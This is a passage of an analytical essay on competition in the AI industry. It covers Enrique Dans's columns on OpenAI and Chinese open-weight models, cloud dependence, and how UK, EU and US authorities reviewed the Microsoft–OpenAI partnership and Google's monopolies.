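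Dans also wrote in his June post that model intelligence was becoming abundant, as computing and electricity had before it, and that the scarce thing was now the system a company builds around its models. If that is true, OpenAI cannot dominate just by having the best model. It would have to own the place where its customers' accumulated learning is stored, and Dans's case for lock-in would then rest much more on products and data than on the cost of training.

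In July, Dans (2026) argued in *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto* ("The empire of black boxes discovers the fear of open source") that China did not always need to beat the best American model. It could come close, charge a fraction of the price and let anyone download and change the result. His examples were DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Price matters more as companies adopt agents, which run for long periods and process millions of tokens.

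Dans attributes the low prices largely to better mathematics. With a "mixture of experts", only part of the model runs for each token, so a very large model needs much less calculation than its size suggests. Latent attention compresses what the model stores about the text so far. DeepSeek also popularised GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, without a second large model to evaluate them. Dans thinks American limits on chip exports encouraged this work, because companies that cannot buy more processors have to use their existing ones more efficiently.

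### Where the dependence goes

Evidence from 2026 shows demand for open-weight models but not how large it is. In a companion post, *La apertura que Silicon Valley quiere cerrar* (Dans, 2026), Dans cited press reports that Chinese models were winning users among American companies and developers, but he gave no market share. He also mentioned that Moonshot had temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions after Kimi K3 came out because it lacked the capacity to serve them. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and an open model of its own, which suggests that it expects chip buyers and investors to care how well such models run.

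Moonshot's shortage of compute is the most revealing of these facts. The company had an attractive model and more customers than it could handle. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but at one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single GPU. A large bank could buy the machines to run it, but most start-ups would rent them, probably from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. SOMO's figures show how many of the leading AI start-ups already rely on those three companies.

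Big Tech companies seem to have understood this. OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Washington to act against certain Chinese models, citing national security, intellectual property and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face signed a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft thus opposed OpenAI, despite its stake in the company, on an issue that matters greatly to OpenAI's business.

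Dans attributes the split to what each company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on good models staying scarce. Nvidia earns money whichever model runs on its processors, and Microsoft can rent out its cloud for any of them. Meta does not want its products to depend on a competitor's model. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would also give it an important part of the distribution of open models.

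Dans's account of the motives is persuasive, but a company can profit from a restriction and still have a good argument for it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a dangerous one is a problem whether or not OpenAI profits from restricting it. Dans accepts that the authorities should investigate distillation when it involves fraud or breach of contract, but he finds it hard to take the wider complaint seriously from companies that trained their own models on other people's work.

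Cheap models change less for consumers. Someone who uses ChatGPT for free has no bill to cut, and may not know or care which model is behind it. Habit, saved conversations and, increasingly, connections to other services keep that person there. In May 2026 Dans wrote about a trial that let some American subscribers connect ChatGPT to their bank accounts, cards, investments and debts. He called it a hugely interesting frontier. A rival company whose chatbot gave equally good advice would still have to persuade users to connect all those accounts again.

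On this evidence, cheap open models weaken model makers' hold on business customers, especially those with large bills and competent engineers. They do much less to weaken the hold of chip designers and cloud providers, and may even bring those companies more customers. OpenAI's best protection is probably ChatGPT's enormous audience, which rivals cannot gain by downloading an open model. Dans's November column is therefore more convincing about distribution than about the cost of building models, although he gave more space to the cost.

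### Dependence on China

Dans does not see Chinese models as a simple escape from American companies. In January he wrote in *Geopolitica tecnologica* (Dans, 2026) that "dependence is vulnerability," and in July he applied the idea to China. Xi Jinping had just told a conference in Shanghai that AI was a collective heritage of humanity and promised developing countries training and other help. In *China no quiere conquistar el mundo* ("China does not want to conquer the world"), Dans (2026) considered the offer both useful and self-interested. He argued that China gives its models away because standards, platforms and infrastructure create dependence. Whoever supplies them influences where data is stored, which other suppliers people use and what they come to see as normal.

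Dans added that an open model does not guarantee an open supply chain or a neutral cloud, or rule out back doors and censorship. Chinese developers have to respect the Communist Party's political values and avoid certain subjects. He had raised this in February 2025 with the example of Tiananmen Square, fearing that events missing from the models might eventually disappear from collective memory. He compared dependence on American companies with dependence on the Chinese state, but denied that the two offers were equivalent, since the Chinese one could lower prices, weaken oligopolies and give poorer countries more room to act.

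Dans's link with Huawei is a reason to read his praise of Chinese technology with some care, though this column hardly flatters the Chinese government.

The mechanism he describes is close to the one in his column on OpenAI. In both cases a supplier makes itself useful, others build on what it provides, and leaving becomes difficult. A downloaded model gives its user more protection than a subscription, because Moonshot cannot raise the price of a copy that a company runs on its own machines, or switch it off, whereas OpenAI can do both with a model it hosts. But a company that wants next year's version depends on Moonshot still releasing it for free.

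## Whether competition authorities should intervene

In his November 2025 column, Dans wrote that if OpenAI followed the Big Tech script to the end, Europe and Spain would have to regulate it and also secure competition, innovation and diversity, so that no single company could impose its standards and business models on everyone else. He mentioned Microsoft as OpenAI's ally but did not call for action against the alliance.

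### Dans's proposals

Dans has written about antitrust law mainly in connection with Google. When a US court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, Dans wrote that "we" had known this since 2015 at the latest.

The remedies imposed on Google have disappointed Dans. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX, its exchange for online advertising, although she had found that the company illegally monopolised part of that business. A year earlier Judge Amit Mehta had refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser in the search case. Dans (2026), in *Google*, a post subtitled "two illegal monopolies… and no consequences", argued that no remedy works without structural separation, which means making a company sell the business that gave it the monopoly. He dismissed orders to share some data, be more transparent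 or stop openly favouring one's own products, writing that they rely on the company that eliminated competition to restore it.

Dans blamed American courts, which he said had weakened antitrust law for decades, and President Trump, who has threatened tariffs against countries that act against US technology companies. He expected a new case against Amazon to end the same way. According to Dans, the last company forced to break up was the telephone company AT&T, in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year.

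Separation would achieve less in the case of Microsoft and OpenAI. If Microsoft sold its stake of about 27%, OpenAI would still be committed to buying Azure services, and Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's technology. The kind of rule that Dans considers cosmetic might help customers more. Customers leaving a cloud provider need to get their data out cheaply and in a usable form, whoever owns the provider.

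His other proposals have little to do with competition law. In April 2026, *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?* (Dans, 2026) warned that AI could reinforce monopolies and called for governments to regulate it, audit it and subject it to explicit social goals. In June, *¿Y si la inteligencia artificial tuviera accionistas ciudadanos?* (Dans, 2026) discussed the details of Bernie Sanders's public fund, which Dans later preferred to Altman's offer of 5%. A one-off tax, paid in shares by AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, would give the fund about $7 trillion in assets. This would change who profits from AI without adding competitors, and a fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic might even prefer that they did not undercut each other.

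Dans does not seem to have a European copy of OpenAI in mind. Dans (2026) wrote in *La oportunidad de Europa en inteligencia artificial* that asking how Europe can compete without controlling the largest models might be deeply misleading. The European Commission is more ambitious and wants Europe to have its own chips, cloud computing and AI, as Muñoz (2026) reported in September in *Europe does not want to depend on foreign technology*. This is industrial policy, which competition authorities cannot carry out for the Commission because their power to stop a company from shutting out rivals does not let them create new ones.

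None of these columns and posts takes a position on whether an authority should have blocked or changed the alliance.

### The control test

Competition authorities first had to decide whether Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI was a merger they could review. That was never in doubt when Microsoft bought the video game company Activision Blizzard, a long-running case that Dans called a soap opera in 2023.

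On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Germany's competition authority announced that it could not review the partnership because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence over it.

The European Commission also looked at the alliance. Under EU law, control means the ability to exercise "decisive influence" over a company on a lasting basis. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not acquired control over OpenAI. Both authorities said they would keep watching investments of this kind.

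The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took longer and published much more. UK law recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to influence a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy without a controlling interest.
- **Legal control** comes with a controlling interest.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company any of these levels of control over another, as well as a move from a lower level to a higher one.

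Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. By then it was too late for the CMA to review what had happened in 2019, so the admission did Microsoft little harm. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed public account of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, even though the authority removed many passages for commercial confidentiality. It grouped the evidence by the source of that influence.

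| Source of influence | Signs of Microsoft's influence | Signs of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Microsoft was the largest investor and used that position to influence commercial policy | It had no director on the board, and OpenAI raised money from others |
| Compute | Microsoft's position as supplier affected what OpenAI could sell and whom it could work with | From January 2025 OpenAI could get more compute elsewhere |
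| Technology and sales rights | Microsoft had an exclusive licence, with some exceptions | OpenAI developed models independently and pursued some deals with other companies |

OpenAI first told the CMA's inquiry that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The names of the inputs are redacted. OpenAI had a reason to complain because it was about to negotiate its restructuring with Microsoft, but the CMA also found support for the later account in the companies' internal documents.

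In the first half of 2023, for example, OpenAI wanted to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and it approached Microsoft about the idea. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product through OpenAI's API, as any developer could. OpenAI evidently thought it had to ask Microsoft, although the published decision does not establish that Microsoft vetoed the project.

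Microsoft cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple as evidence of OpenAI's independence, but the CMA noted that Microsoft seemed content with that deal. OpenAI's fundraising is better evidence, because it showed that OpenAI could get large sums from companies that had no obligations to Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, with Microsoft also taking part, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

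The CMA had opened the inquiry because it suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return after his dismissal had given Microsoft more control over OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with control. But the CMA also thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

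On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership in its current form. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had announced that change only six weeks earlier, so the decision would have been less clear-cut in 2024.

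The CMA did not decide whether the alliance was good for competition, and it said that its decision was not a finding that there were no concerns. Many headlines therefore overstated the decision by saying the alliance had been "cleared".

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported some critics' suspicion that government pressure to put economic growth first may have guided the CMA. In January 2025 the government had replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. TechRadar also pointed out that the decision came a day after the inquiry began. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), gives 4 March 2025 as the formal launch, but the authority had been collecting comments and documents since December 2023. The new compute terms are enough to explain the result, although they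 do not rule out political pressure.

The same test would probably have the same result now. Microsoft's 27% stake gives it influence, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Microsoft's main cloud rivals and ended the exclusivity. A company under Microsoft's control would probably not have done either.

### Influence that merger law misses

The CMA had two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 its merger staff saw no reason to, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a note about its new $10 billion agreement. They again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreement did not change Microsoft's position.

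Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they left nobody to examine the alliance's effect on competition. Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI while the deal was still too small to matter, and by the time the deal became important, too much time had passed to review that influence.

This could happen again, because large technology companies often invest without taking control. In a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Shaxson and Rock counted more than 9,500 investments by Big Tech companies. Google made 20 in 2010, a peak of 743 in 2022 and 608 in 2024, while its acquisitions fell. The count is a poor measure of how much influence Google gained, because it treats a small stake in an unknown start-up the same as billions of dollars in a leading laboratory. But it shows how many deals authorities would miss if they reviewed only acquisitions.

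The EU's Digital Markets Act does not extend the Commission's powers over mergers, as Górriz López (2024) notes in *Reglamento de mercados digitales*, which compares the Act with the EU's rules on abuse of dominance. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions, but only those that would give them control. Górriz López does praise the Act's preventive approach and short deadlines.

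Lawmakers could let authorities review minority stakes, or reopen an old deal once the start-up has become important. The first option would subject hundreds of harmless investments a year to review unless it applied only to large ones. The second would leave investors unsure for years whether their deal would be reopened, and some might not invest. A rule limited to very large investments with exclusive supply terms would have covered Microsoft's 2023 agreement and exempted most start-ups.

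### Inquiries outside merger control

After deciding that it could not review the alliance as a merger, the Commission asked about the exclusivity clauses in the contract. An agreement can break competition law even if neither company controls the other. Most of the exclusivity no longer applies, so the Commission has much less to prohibit.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of AI partnerships, requiring information from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that these deals can give the investor rights over the start-up, return much of the money to the investor as cloud spending, and make it expensive for the start-up to change supplier. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC also has a broader investigation into Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses, which the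 press reported was continuing in 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers, although they do not meet the Digital Markets Act's usual size thresholds. It was still pursuing the matter in June 2026. These cases concern the cloud layer as a whole and do not depend on who controls OpenAI.

The EU has enforced the Act. Riesco Pérez (2026) reported in *Bruselas multa a Google con 890 millones de euros* that the Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026 for favouring its own services in search and restricting offers in its Google Play app store. The fine would not satisfy Dans, because Google keeps every asset. It is also small. Dans valued the company at more than $4 trillion, and the fine is a few hundredths of one per cent of that. Whether Google changes how it ranks results and treats app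 developers matters more than the size of the fine.

### The case for and against intervention

OpenAI itself has asked for intervention. In September 2025 it complained to the Commission that it struggled to compete with entrenched companies, and asked officials to stop large platforms from locking in their customers. It was negotiating with Microsoft at the time and had an interest in making the established companies look strong. Still, if a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily reach customers through other companies' platforms, as OpenAI told regulators, smaller developers must find it even harder.

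Meta announced new WhatsApp terms that would bar rival AI assistants from using the service to talk to people, and OpenAI said it would withdraw ChatGPT from WhatsApp as a result. The European Commission and the Italian competition authority opened investigations into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position.

The argument for restraint is stronger for the alliance, because it gave Google a serious rival and the partners loosened it without being ordered to. Judge Mehta cited competition from generative AI as a reason for caution when he refused to order the sale of Chrome. Blocking Microsoft's investment in 2019 might have prevented some of that competition.

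Regulatory scrutiny may have helped loosen the alliance. Authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States were examining it for much of the period in which it loosened. Microsoft gave up its seat as a board observer in July 2024, less than two weeks after Vestager said the Commission would look at the exclusivity clauses. It also loosened the compute terms while the UK inquiry was open, and the change helped its case there. OpenAI's need for more compute was probably the main reason for that change, but an open investigation may have made it easier for Microsoft to agree.

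The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group generally wary of regulation, told the Commission that AI should not become its own category under the Digital Markets Act. ICLE argued that AI is a collection of different technologies and uses, and that treating it as one service would lead to bad rules and discourage innovation. This is a good objection to a category called "AI", but a weaker one to action against a particular service. The Act already lists cloud computing, search engines and virtual assistants, and a chatbot can do the job of the last two.

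When to intervene is harder to settle. Dans fears that what looks inevitable now may become irreversible, which is a reason to act early. But an authority that acts too early may protect existing companies from better competitors. This risk is greatest for foundation models, where new developers keep appearing. Waiting is less likely to solve the problem in cloud computing, where the three largest companies' combined share has barely changed.

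Switching cloud providers will become cheaper in the EU even without a competition case. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban providers from charging customers to switch, including for moving their data out. In the invented example of the start-up with contracts to check, the ban would remove part of the $40,000 cost of switching, but the start-up would still have to pay for new security settings and for running two systems at once.

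### The debate in Spain

Three employees of Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, discussed these questions in *Inteligencia artificial: impacto económico, competencia y regulación* (Otero Martín, Martín Alonso and Velasco Sanzo, 2026), a March 2026 working paper for Fedea, an economic research foundation in Madrid. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not the CNMC's official position.

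The three authors' economic argument is close to Dans's. They expect that, in theory, high entry costs and lock-in will leave the market to a few companies. But they also cite the OECD, which said in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether AI was actually becoming concentrated. Dans was much less hesitant in his November column.

They are also more specific than Dans about what a dominant company might do wrong. It could build its own AI into a popular product and exclude rivals, or sell AI only to customers who buy something else. It could refuse competitors access to compute or data. A chip maker could offer loyalty discounts that persuade customers to buy nearly everything from it. An authority can investigate each of these with its existing powers, without proving that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

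Otero Martín and colleagues, judging by their examples, seem to favour watching companies' conduct case by case, and they do not propose breaking any up. Dans wants governments to secure diversity before one company dominates. Spain can do some of that through public purchasing. The CNMC uses a generative AI tool called BACO to search and summarise documents. Its developers designed it to work with any language model so that the authority can change supplier easily. Other public bodies could ask for the same when they buy AI.
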